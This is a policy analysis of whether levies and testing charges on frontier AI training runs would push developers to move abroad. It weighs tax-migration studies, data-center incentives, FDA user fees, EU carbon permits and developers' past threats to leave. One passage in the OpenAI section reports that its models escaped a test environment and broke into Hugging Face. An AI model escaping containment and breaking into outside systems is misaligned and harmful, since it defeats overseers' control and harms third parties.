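In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) used patent records from the late 1970s to 2010 to track moves between states by the 5% of inventors with the most patents. If these scientists could keep 1% more of their income after personal tax in one state than in another, migration to that state rose by about 1.8%. The figure for state corporate tax was similar, at 1.9%. Academic scientists did not respond to corporate tax, which suggests that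 the scientists in companies were following jobs.

These percentages describe changes in the number of scientists who move each year, not the share of a state's scientists who leave. If 100 star scientists a year moved from one state to another, the personal tax change would raise that by 1.8%, to about 102. The effect can build up over many years, but it gives little support to the idea that a laboratory would empty soon after a levy. A per-run levy also would not directly reduce researchers' pay, and would affect them mainly if their employer moved their jobs.

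The standard summary of how taxes affect investment between countries is *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* by de Mooij and Ederveen (2003). They converted the results of 25 studies to a common measure and found that a one-percentage-point increase in a country's tax rate typically reduced foreign investment there by about 3.3%. The results varied widely with the type of investment and the tax rate each study used. Some of the investment was purely financial, such as putting money into an existing subsidiary or buying a local firm, and did not require moving a factory or laboratory.

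### Data centers and sales-tax exemptions

The closest evidence on where companies build data centers comes from US states, most of which exempt large data centers from sales tax on equipment. In 2019, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the legislature's research staff, estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have happened in Virginia without it. The commission could not observe what the companies would have done otherwise, so its estimate is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect.

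It is also much higher than usual estimates for business incentives. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change the location decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. Data centers could well be more sensitive than average, because they spend unusually large sums on equipment, replace it every few years and employ few local people, and because many states can offer them land and power.

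If a one-gigawatt site contained $25 billion of taxable equipment, Virginia's 5.3% sales tax would come to about $1.3 billion. That is similar to the earlier compute levy example, in which the levy and testing charge on four large runs a year would cost $1.1 billion over five years. If companies choose between Virginia and Ohio partly to avoid the sales tax, a US state that introduced the levy and testing charge on its own could lose sites to its neighbors. A federal charge would be harder to escape, because companies would have to find the same land, power and construction workers abroad.

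A company can also move its computing work elsewhere and keep the building. In August 2009 Microsoft announced that it would move Azure, its new cloud service, out of its data center in Quincy, Washington, because of a change in local tax law. The state had ruled that data centers did not qualify for a sales-tax exemption meant for manufacturers. Microsoft kept the building and expanded the site after Washington passed an exemption for data centers in 2010.

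Azure was still in testing and had few customers, so the move was much easier than it would be now. It also took only a few months, because Microsoft already had another large data center in Texas. A developer facing a per-run levy could respond the same way if it had enough spare capacity in an untaxed place.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What moved | How fast | What held firms in place |
|---|---|---|---|
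| Bitcoin mining | Machines, then new investment | Weeks to months | Shortage of powered sites; customs; for some, the option of hiding |
| Heavy industry | Some production and investment | Years | Costly plants, transport costs, free allowances |
| R&D in US states | Research budgets | Years | Existing laboratories and staff |
| Star scientists | A few more people each year | Years | Jobs, homes and families |
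| Foreign investment | New projects and finance | Years | Local customers and existing operations |
| Data centers | Choice of the next site; sometimes the computing work | Months for work, years for sites | Grid connections, land and installed equipment |

Outcomes differed partly because the firms had different alternatives to leaving. European factories could burn less fuel, and many did, while Kazakh crypto miners without electricity could only move, hide or shut down. A developer facing a levy is more like the factories, since it can train more efficiently, do fewer runs or pay. A ban on large training runs would leave it with fewer options and probably drive more work abroad than a levy would.

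Firms also moved fastest when they had somewhere ready to go. Känzig and colleagues mention a Chinese study in which companies facing strict energy rules shifted some production to unregulated firms in the same group instead of becoming more efficient. Chinese cryptocurrency miners found sites in Texas and Kazakhstan within months. When miners later left Kazakhstan, some lost their machines to Russian customs on the way.

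Companies are also more likely to respond when a charge is large compared with their other costs. Kazakhstan's first levy added a few percent to a typical miner's electricity bill and had no visible effect. Virginia's sales tax exemption saves data centers 5.3% of the price of equipment, their largest cost, and appears to matter a great deal.

### Why averages say little about one developer

The charges in the earlier example add 6% to 8% to the full cost of developing a model. If AI developers responded like the companies in Wilson's study, they would cut research in the charging country by 15% to 20%, though they may respond differently.

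A 20% cut could mean that each of the five developers moved a fifth of its work or, if they were the same size, that four stayed and one left completely. In the first case, a government that wants to inspect training runs would still oversee most of every developer's work. In the second, it would no longer oversee any of the work of the developer that left.

An average also doesn't show the charge at which a particular company would leave. A developer that would lose $400 million a year by moving would stay at an annual charge of $390 million and leave at $410 million. Statistical studies find a smooth response because they combine many companies with different thresholds, but five developers are too few to produce one.

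The small number of frontier developers also matters because if one of five left, others could follow or the government could lower the charge. By contrast, when one scientist leaves Illinois, the tax rate there stays the same and the other scientists barely notice. None of the studies measures whether one departure leads to others or to a lower charge.

The loss might not show up in tax records at all if developers kept their existing sites and built new ones abroad. Kazakhstan's hashrate was 25 EH/s in January 2022, and Philpot puts it at about 22 EH/s in early 2026. The two sources use different methods, but the country seems to have about as much mining power now as it did then. Global hashrate grew almost sixfold over the same four years, so Kazakhstan's share fell from 13% to 2%.

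## Whether public safety spending offsets the charges

A government could spend some of the revenue from charging AI developers on things they want. This would weaken a developer's incentive to leave only if the developer values what the money buys and would lose the benefit by moving. Spending that helps a developer equally in every country may make the charge less unpopular, but the developer would still save just as much by moving.

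### Ways to spend $55 million

In the earlier example, a developer owes a $50 million levy and a $5 million testing charge on each large training run, or $55 million in total. Suppose another country charges nothing, and the home government spends the money on one of the uses in the table. The values are invented, and each day of delay costs $13.7 million, as before.

| Use of the revenue | Net burden if the developer trains at home | Net burden if it trains abroad | Saved by leaving |
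|---|---|---|---|
| General oversight, worth nothing to the developer | $55 million | $0 | $55 million |
| Published safety research, worth $10 million to it | $45 million | −$10 million | $55 million |
| Public tests that replace $8 million of its own testing | $47 million | $0 | $47 million |
| $30 million of chip time for runs at home | $25 million | $0 | $25 million |
| Compulsory test cut from 21 days to 14 for every model | $247 million | $197 million | $50 million |
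| Compulsory test cut to 14 days only for models trained at home | $247 million | $293 million | −$46 million |

Published safety research lowers a developer's net burden but gives it no reason to stay in the country, because its staff can read the same papers abroad. Some of the benefit may be local. For example, a public laboratory trains people who may later want jobs nearby, but this takes years and is uncertain.

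General oversight, such as inspections and emergency planning, mainly protects the public. Developers might gain if oversight made customers trust AI more, but any developer selling its models in the country would get that benefit, wherever it trained them.

Subsidised chip time rewards developers for staying, but it is worth its full price to them only if they would have bought those hours anyway. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute can also make an AI race less safe. Alberta's rule that operators can set the levy against provincial income tax works in a similar way to the subsidy, for companies that owe enough tax.

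Faster testing is the most valuable use in the table, and also the easiest to misjudge. In the last two rows, the law requires a test before a model goes on sale at home, so the developer pays the $5 million fee and waits for the result wherever it trains. Suppose that before the charges, the test was free but took 21 days, and the delay cost the developer $288 million. The government then uses the charges to hire more testers, who finish in 14 days. The developer now pays $55 million in charges and loses $192 million to delay, so it is $41 million better off than before. But if it trained abroad, it would get the same 14-day test without paying the $50 million levy.

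Faster testing keeps training in the country only if models trained there are cleared sooner than models trained abroad. That difference could be justified, because a regulator that can inspect a run while it is under way could prepare its tests earlier than one that first sees the model after training. In the last row of the table, this seven-day head start is worth $96 million, which is more than the levy.

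The result depends heavily on the cost of delay. If a late release only postpones the developer's profit, saving seven days is worth about $10 million, and training at home is still $40 million more expensive. If the test would finish before the product is ready anyway, a faster test is worth nothing.

A government could also offer developers legal protection instead of money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that feared one enormous claim might value this protection at far more than $55 million, though people harmed by such misuse could lose a way to get compensation. Developers could get the protection wherever they trained their models, unless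 the law made training in a particular country a condition.

### What drug companies get for their fees

The main precedent for paying a regulator to work faster is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them in the United States. By the early 1990s the FDA had long backlogs, and in 1992 Congress let it collect fees from drug companies. In exchange, the agency agreed to performance goals, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

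The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for the 2027 fiscal year. A company pays $4.6 million to submit an application with clinical data and half that for one without. It then pays $416,857 a year for each approved product. A small business can ask for a waiver on its first application, and the agency refunds 75% of the fee if it refuses to accept an application for review. The full application fee is close to the $5 million testing charge in the example.

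The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For wholly new drugs, those periods begin after a 60-day initial check. Before the fees, a new drug commonly waited two years or more for approval, but by the late 1990s the typical wait was little more than a year. The fees and the goals were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra money.

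In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews were worth $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies, well above the fees the companies had paid. They estimated that the combined gain to companies and patients was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

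Deadlines may also have encouraged hasty decisions. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have later safety problems. FDA staff disputed the data. An AI regulator that promised a decision in 14 days could face similar pressure, particularly if an unexpected result on day 13 called for more tests.

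Another worry is that a regulator may become dependent on the companies it regulates. About half of the FDA's annual budget comes from user fees, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry before each renewal. If Congress did not renew them, the FDA would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers.

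During the latest fee negotiations, in November 2025, the FDA proposed higher fees for companies that held their phase 1 trials, usually the first tests of a drug in people, outside the United States. It wanted to "anchor clinical development in the United States", according to BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad*. The industry replied that user fees might not be the right tool for this, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*.

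BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) describes how, by April 2026, a $10 million charge for first trials abroad had been replaced by a $2 million reduction for trials in the United States. The fee advantage of an American trial therefore fell from $10 million to $2 million. The new terms would begin with the 2028 fiscal year if Congress agrees, so nobody knows yet whether companies will move any trials in response. But the companies that pay the fees clearly had a strong influence on how the FDA could use them.

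Frontier developers could have even more influence, because an AI regulator would have only about five companies to charge. The drug-fee program, by contrast, gets about 80% of its revenue from yearly charges on approved products, according to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. RAPS puts the program's base revenue for 2027 at $1.52 billion, which implies charges on roughly 3,000 products.

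### Why a training levy is different

A drug company pays FDA fees because it wants to sell in the United States. A Swiss company pays the same application fee as an American one, and moving a laboratory from Boston to Basel would not lower the fee. Because the fees are market-based, drug companies' continued payment of them is weak evidence about whether AI developers would stay and pay a place-based levy.

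The fees also shortened an existing wait. Drug approval was compulsory and slow long before 1992, so companies had a clear reason to pay for more reviewers. The United States has no compulsory test for AI models before release. If Congress introduced a test and a fee together, even a quick test would add delay, and developers would be paying to shorten a delay that the same law had created.

The comparison would be more useful if AI testing were already compulsory and overloaded, because developers might then accept a fee for the same reason drug companies did. The fee would still have to be on selling a model. If it were on domestic training, developers could train abroad and still have the finished model tested through the same queue.

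### What public testing costs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government office for testing frontier models, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $11 million and reports that the administration asked for $28 million for 2027. CAISI's 2026 budget is about a fifth of what one developer in the example would pay for a single run.

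Members of Congress have suggested larger sums. A bill to give CAISI a legal basis, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects the center to need closer to $100 million. An earlier draft he wrote with Lori Trahan would authorise that amount each year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

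A government could pay for all of this from testing charges, without the levy. If five developers each did one or two large runs a year, a $5 million charge per run would raise $25 million to $50 million, about enough for the $28 million request. Raising $100 million would take a charge of $10 million to $20 million per run. Even that is much less than $55 million, so developers would have less to gain by leaving.

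With four runs each, as in the example, the five developers would pay $100 million a year in testing charges and $1 billion in levies. Even if CAISI received the full $100 million that Obernolte has in mind, the levy would raise ten times that much. The government would have to give most of the levy back to developers in some other form, or accept that they would get little for their money.

More funding may not make testing faster. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources but that the government struggles to recruit testing experts, who can earn much more in private companies. If a regulator hired these experts from developers, it might slow the developers' own safety work.

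CAISI's test results also don't determine whether a developer can release a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer that paid CAISI for a quick test could still have to wait for White House approval. Paying a fee would be worth more to developers if a completed test gave them the right to release the model.

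Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer. That would put the institute's budget at around $60 million. The British government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. The EU AI Office's cost is hard to isolate because the office is part of the European Commission's digital department.

Developers can benefit from public testing without moving to the country that pays for it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have published several weaknesses that the British institute found in their models, although both companies do most of their large-scale computing in the United States. In the table's terms, the British tests resemble published research more than chip time reserved for domestic training runs.

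Developers are also willing to contribute to public safety work without a levy, at least on terms they choose. *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology industry association techUK, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a government biosecurity program. The companies will probably spend less than that, because they pay for the computing a credit uses, not the price they charge customers for it. They may also hope to win future contracts.

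### Compensating the firms that might leave

A government could pay the developers that would otherwise leave, instead of buying services for every developer. The EU tried something similar when it gave heavy industry free carbon permits. The permits met both conditions for an offset, because companies could use or sell them and a plant that closed lost its allocation.

Martin, Muûls and colleagues examined how well the EU had targeted this help in a 2013 paper, *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*. The *American Economic Review** published a version of it in 2014. In the autumn of 2009, they telephoned managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries and asked whether carbon prices would force the firm to move production away or close the site. The interviewers scored the answers from 1 (no harm) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 meaning a loss of at least 10% of production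 or jobs. The managers did not know their answers were being scored, which gave them less reason to exaggerate.

Most firms did not expect to leave Europe. The average score was 1.87 across all firms and 2.14 for those in the EU's emissions trading system. Glass, iron and steel, and cement makers were among the most vulnerable, but no industry's average firm expected to close and leave Europe.

The interviewers also asked how the answer would change if the firm got free permits for 80% of its emissions. This question matters more to a government with limited money, because compensation does the most good where it changes a firm's decision about whether to stay or leave, especially if many jobs or emissions depend on it. Most firms in the sample said free permits would make no difference.

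To measure the total risk, Martin and colleagues converted each score into a probability of leaving. A score of 1 became a 1% chance, 3 became 10% and 5 became 99%. They then calculated how many jobs would be at risk under different ways of sharing out the permits.

| Way of sharing out free permits | Permits, as a share of emissions | Jobs at risk, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules from 2013 | 52.3% | 6.9% |
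| The same number, given to the firms where they reduce job risk most | 52.3% | 2.9% |
| The fewest permits that give the same job risk as the EU rules | 1.6% | 6.9% |

The last row means that, on these estimates, about 97% of the free permits did nothing to protect jobs. The sample is small, so the 1.6% could be as high as 7%. The permits did better at preventing emissions from moving abroad, but the EU could have achieved the same result there with permits for 13% of emissions.

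The EU missed its target partly because it judged whole industries by how much they traded outside Europe. Martin and colleagues found that a firm's risk of leaving was related to how much carbon it used, but hardly at all to its industry's trade. An industry may export a lot because it depends on skills or suppliers found only at home, as Swiss watchmaking does. An AI developer in San Francisco with customers worldwide could look equally exposed to foreign competition and still have strong reasons to stay.

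The estimates depend on what managers said in 2009 and on the probabilities the researchers chose, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the scores do match some real behavior, since industries with high scores did worse on employment from 2001 to 2007 when energy at home became more expensive than energy abroad.

To apply the same method to the five developers, suppose each pays $220 million a year, and that leaving would cost them $50 million, $150 million, $200 million, $400 million and $600 million a year. The last two would stay without any help. The other three would gain $170 million, $70 million and $20 million a year by leaving. A rebate of $70 million for everyone would keep four developers and cost $350 million a year. Separate payments of $70 million and $20 million to the two that need them would keep the same four for $90 million. Keeping the remaining developer would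 take another $170 million, which might be more than its presence was worth.

It is hard for a government to tell which developers would actually leave, since each has a reason to claim that it will. Martin and colleagues suggest a rule based on facts that governments can check. Allocating emissions permits by a firm's past emissions and number of employees would have achieved 58% of the possible reduction in the risk to jobs. But they had data on hundreds of firms, and a government with five developers has too few to work out such a rule. It would have to negotiate, and a developer that saw a rival get a rebate for threatening to leave could make the same threat.

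### The proposed tax credit for security research

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintain a public policy for managing risks. The credit would expire after ten years.

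The value of a research tax credit depends on whether it reduces the developer's tax bill or its taxable income. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $1 billion in income that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a 25% credit, or $10 million. A tax credit normally comes straight off the tax bill, which would save the developer $10 million. But Haykel treats the $10 million as income on which the developer pays no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that saves only $2.1 million, so the subsidy is about 5% of the research spending rather than 25%.

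The difference is large enough to decide whether the credit could offset a levy. A developer would need to spend $880 million on qualifying research to recover $220 million a year from a true 25% credit, and almost $4.2 billion under Haykel's version. A developer with no taxable profit would get nothing from either version, though Haykel suggests Congress could let such companies receive the credit as cash or sell it.

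The requirement to spend more each year could also reward uneven spending. A developer that spent a steady $40 million a year would get no credit after the first year. If it instead alternated between $20 million and $60 million, its average spending would be the same, but it could claim $15 million every second year. Congress could avoid this by giving the credit only on spending above an average of several years, though this would also make the credit much smaller.

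It may be hard to decide what counts as security research. The eight qualifying areas include data privacy, transparency and human-AI collaboration, and developers already do some of this work to improve their products. A developer could relabel that work and collect the credit without making its models any safer. The publication requirement would help outsiders notice this, but a company might also leave its most useful research out of its claim to keep it from rivals.

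The proposal would do little to keep training runs in the United States because it does not restrict where the research or training must happen. A developer could train abroad, avoid the levy and still claim the credit against its American taxes. If Congress copied the existing US research credit, which excludes work done abroad, the new credit would give developers a reason to keep safety researchers in the country. To keep training there too, Congress would have to make the credit depend on where developers train their models.

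The credit has a political advantage. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax laws with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Haykel's group designed its proposal for such a tax bill. A levy could presumably go into the same bill, but a compulsory safety test might not qualify. Developers could then pay the levy and receive the credit but not get the faster testing, which would have been worth more to them.

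## What AI developers have said and done about moving

If a government wanted to pay only the developers that would otherwise leave, it would have to decide which threats to leave it believed. Frontier developers and their allies have warned several times that new rules would drive companies, staff or products elsewhere. None of these warnings concerned a compute levy, but they can be compared with what the companies did next.

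### OpenAI's threat to leave the EU

On 24 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists in London how the company would respond to the EU's draft AI Act: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He was worried that the draft might classify large general models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have brought extra safety requirements. He objected that OpenAI might be technically unable to meet them, but he did not mention their cost.

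Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to operate in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). In the meantime, the EU's internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, had said the rules were not negotiable. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers would not let Altman blackmail them. The Decoder (2023) doubted that OpenAI had ever planned to leave a market of more than 500 million people to Google.

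OpenAI has since become more involved in Europe. In July 2025 it announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general models can comply with the Act. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* says that EU countries are some of OpenAI's top markets and that the company had asked to join groups bidding to build "AI gigafactories", large data centers that the EU is promoting. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) reported that the company had also endorsed a code on labelling AI-generated content and was supplying European cyber agencies with its most advanced models.

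Altman was not necessarily bluffing, because the law changed. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own set of duties, so OpenAI never had to decide whether it could operate under the draft he had criticised. He had also told Reuters that he expected the EU to pull the draft back. His threat was to stop serving European customers, which would not have moved any of OpenAI's training.

### The warnings about California's SB 1047

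California came closer to compulsory testing in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models above a size and cost threshold. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, make sure they could shut the models down, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. Developers that broke the rules could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties.

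The investment firm a16z warned that the bill would have a chilling effect on "AI investment and expansion" in the state, according to Fortune (2024). On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would lead California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

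These warnings were about researchers, legal seats and products, but not training clusters. The argument about legal seats was weak, because SB 1047 would have covered San Francisco-based OpenAI even though it is a Delaware corporation. Wiener replied that the claim about talent leaving "makes no sense", since the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were.

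A person familiar with OpenAI's property plans told Bloomberg that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024). Any pause was short, because a month later The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases 350K sf building in San Francisco’s Mission Bay* (2024) reported that OpenAI had taken a 315,000-square-foot building, in the city's biggest office lease of the year. At that point, Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign California's AI bill.

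Newsom vetoed the bill about a week later (Nusca 2024, in *Disorder*). In May he had said that he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries" (GZERO Media 2024). The lease suggests that OpenAI did not see the bill as a reason to leave San Francisco, although the company may have expected a veto. Nobody can know what it would have done if the bill had become law.

Some developers opposed the bill, but Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass it. Musk is also the only owner of a leading developer to have recently moved a head office out of California. He announced in July 2024 that SpaceX, which had not yet merged with xAI, would move to Texas, but his stated reason was a California law about gender identity in schools.

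### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI had lobbied against it. That August, its head of global affairs wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies that followed federal or international safety frameworks as complying with the state's rules (Lehane, 2025).

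That September OpenAI also denied a report that its executives had considered leaving California, according to Hoodline (2025). At the time it needed Rob Bonta, the state attorney general, not to block its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman had told Bonta by phone that he wanted OpenAI to stay in California and would neither leave nor sue if the state blocked the plan. Asianet Newsable, which relayed the Journal's account, said this pledge helped clear the way for a stock market listing.

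OpenAI put part of the pledge in writing on 27 October 2025, about a month after Newsom signed SB 53. In the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters in the state and Bonta agrees not to object to the restructuring. The commitment is subject to the directors' legal duties, and if they decide to move the head office, OpenAI must give 21 days' notice. The agreement does not restrict where OpenAI trains its models. But OpenAI evidently thought the state valued a promise to stay, so a threat to leave would also have given it some leverage.

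The company has grown quickly in California since then. It subleased another 280,000 square feet in San Francisco in March 2026, bringing its office space there to more than a million, according to The Real Deal (2026). It also leased a campus in Mountain View. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year.

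In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing and to improve their cybersecurity. A month earlier, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of compute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

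So OpenAI was asking the state to impose on others a burden it had already accepted. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had told Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage companies often could not. This is a reason to doubt that the largest developers would be the first to leave over a testing charge. A flat $5 million charge per run would hurt them less than it would hurt a new company trying to catch up.

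### New York, Illinois and the tax on billionaires

No frontier developer appears to have announced a move because of New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois audit rules, neither of which applies yet. The RAISE Act can apply to a model offered in New York wherever the company offering it is based. Like SB 1047 and SB 53, it is therefore a poor guide to how developers would respond to a place-based levy.

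California's proposed tax on billionaires is different because it would fall on people according to where they live. Google co-founder Sergey Brin could owe $13 billion and has spent $102 million fighting the proposal, according to a Fortune headline. A founder could try to avoid such a tax by buying a house in another state, while his company kept its offices, engineers and data centers where they were. News that rich founders have left California is therefore not evidence that AI developers have left. The tax is also a much larger incentive to move than the levy in the earlier example, since Brin's possible bill is about 59 times that example's annual charges on a developer doing four large runs.

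### Regulatory arbitrage

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued that American state laws give China an advantage (Lehane, 2025). States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so American developers would bear costs that their Chinese rivals avoid. OpenAI called this "regulatory arbitrage", a phrase that usually describes a company moving to a place with lighter rules, but it did not say that it would move.

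OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in American states that year. It asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier model security, citing SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had already vetoed it. The override would protect developers that joined a voluntary federal testing program. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept some testing in return for relief from other rules, much like the offsets discussed earlier.

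A country can lose AI customers to foreign developers even if no company leaves. If a levy made American developers train smaller models while Chinese developers trained at the same scale as before, some customers might switch to Chinese models. Counts of relocated offices or data centers would not include this loss. A charge based on where developers sell their models would reduce the problem, if the government could collect it from foreign developers.

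### Keeping a model out of a market

In response to EU rules, developers have more often kept products out of the EU than moved development. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. The license for Llama 3.2, released that September, did not let people and companies based in the EU use the multimodal versions directly, though Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them. Meta's complaint was mainly about whether EU data-protection law let it train on Europeans' posts, rather than about safety tests.

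Meta did not have to move a data center or a researcher to withhold a model. Withholding a model also would not help a developer avoid a place-based levy.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a new model adds $5 billion a year to a developer's profit, and that a fifth of that comes from the EU. Keeping the model out of the EU would cost $1 billion a year. Waiting 21 days for a European test while selling the model everywhere else would cost about $58 million. The developer would therefore be much more likely to launch late in the EU than not at all, and a $5 million testing fee would hardly affect the decision. It might still keep the model out if it feared a large fine or had to redesign the model for the EU.

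Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that the Act and the code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe. Meta's decision supports only the warning about deployment. Slower deployment hurts European users, but it doesn't mean that researchers or training runs are leaving, and the EU had few frontier training runs to lose.

### Where developers are building abroad

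Many developers are now planning large data centers outside the United States. The reasons for these projects, and the problems they have met, are mostly unrelated to compute levies or testing charges, though the projects could still be an early sign of leakage.

| Project | Reasons given | Main obstacle so far | Role of tax or testing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Finland | Cool climate, cheap low-carbon power, good networks | Missing environmental assessments | Google called a planned electricity tax increase a risk |
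| Anthropic in Queensland | Backup capacity outside the US, according to the Australian government | Local objections over water, power, noise, roads and housing | None mentioned |
| OpenAI in western Sydney | Backup capacity, as above | Planning approval still needed | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's possible EU gigafactories | European customers, government demand for local computing | Early stage | OpenAI wants simpler rules, mainly for smaller companies |
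| Meta in Alberta | Available power and, according to Meta, a good regulatory environment | Limited grid capacity | Meta went ahead after the levy became law |

In the Australian projects, Anthropic and OpenAI would be tenants in other companies' buildings. OpenAI expects to be the first major customer of a A$7 billion data center in Sydney from late 2027. Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, reports that residents and others sent 595 objections or requests for delay over the Queensland site and only two messages of outright support. The explanation about backup capacity comes from Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, who said that keeping all computing in one country makes companies vulnerable. He has an interest in attracting the companies, so backup capacity may not be their main reason.

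President Trump has threatened to tax American companies' data centers abroad. TechRadar's article on the threat, *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, mentions that Anthropic also plans to build in Canada. OpenAI is due to use the Emirati site described earlier, and the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a data-center hub.

Companies' complaints about the United States are also mostly about power and permits. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) told the White House that state-by-state processes had become one of the biggest barriers to building the energy infrastructure that AI needs. A developer that built abroad to get electricity sooner might have done so even if training runs in America were tax-free.

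### Google and Finland's electricity tax

Finland is the most useful of these cases because Google said in advance that a tax might change its plans. In March 2025 the government decided to raise the electricity tax on large data centers from 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour to the standard rate of 2.24 cents. The following month Google said it was reassessing which countries to build in, according to the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset, which cited the broadcaster Yle. Google saw room to grow in Hamina, Kajaani and Muhos, but called the tax a political risk and said predictability mattered when it compared Finland with other countries.

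With the increase, a one-gigawatt data center running at full load for a year would pay about €192 million (roughly $220 million) more, about the same as the annual charges in the example of four large training runs.

In September 2026 Google announced a €13 billion investment in Finland, its largest in Europe. Mint's *Google's $15 billion AI bet hits a green hurdle* lists the locations as Muhos, Vaala, Kajaani and Hamina, which include all three places Google named when it complained about the tax. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the money would pay for roughly 0.4 gigawatts, and the higher rate would cost Google about €75 million a year on that capacity.

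Google also agreed to buy up to half the output of the Loviisa nuclear plant for 22 years, according to CNews' *Под угрозой крупнейшая инвестиция Google в Европе* (2026). The plant was due to close in 2030 but can now run until 2050. Google presumably valued a long supply of low-carbon electricity more than the old tax rate.

The case has two weaknesses as evidence. First, Google may not face the full cost of the increase if the government softened it or compensated the company in some other way. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo has acknowledged working hard to attract Google, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Finlande, un chantier de data center Google suspendu*. Second, Google might have planned an even larger investment without the tax. The case still shows that a company can publicly reconsider a country over a tax and choose it 17 months later.

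Another company, the trading firm XTX Markets, said in August 2025 that the tax had led it to review its plans to spend more than €1 billion on data centers in Finland. Capacity's *Will Finland’s move to cut data centre tax breaks damage investment?* compares Finland with Sweden, which ended a similar tax break in 2023 and whose data-center market has since grown rapidly. It also mentions Ireland, where the grid operator stopped considering new connections until 2028. There, as in Kazakhstan, a shortage of power restricts data centers more than a tax does.

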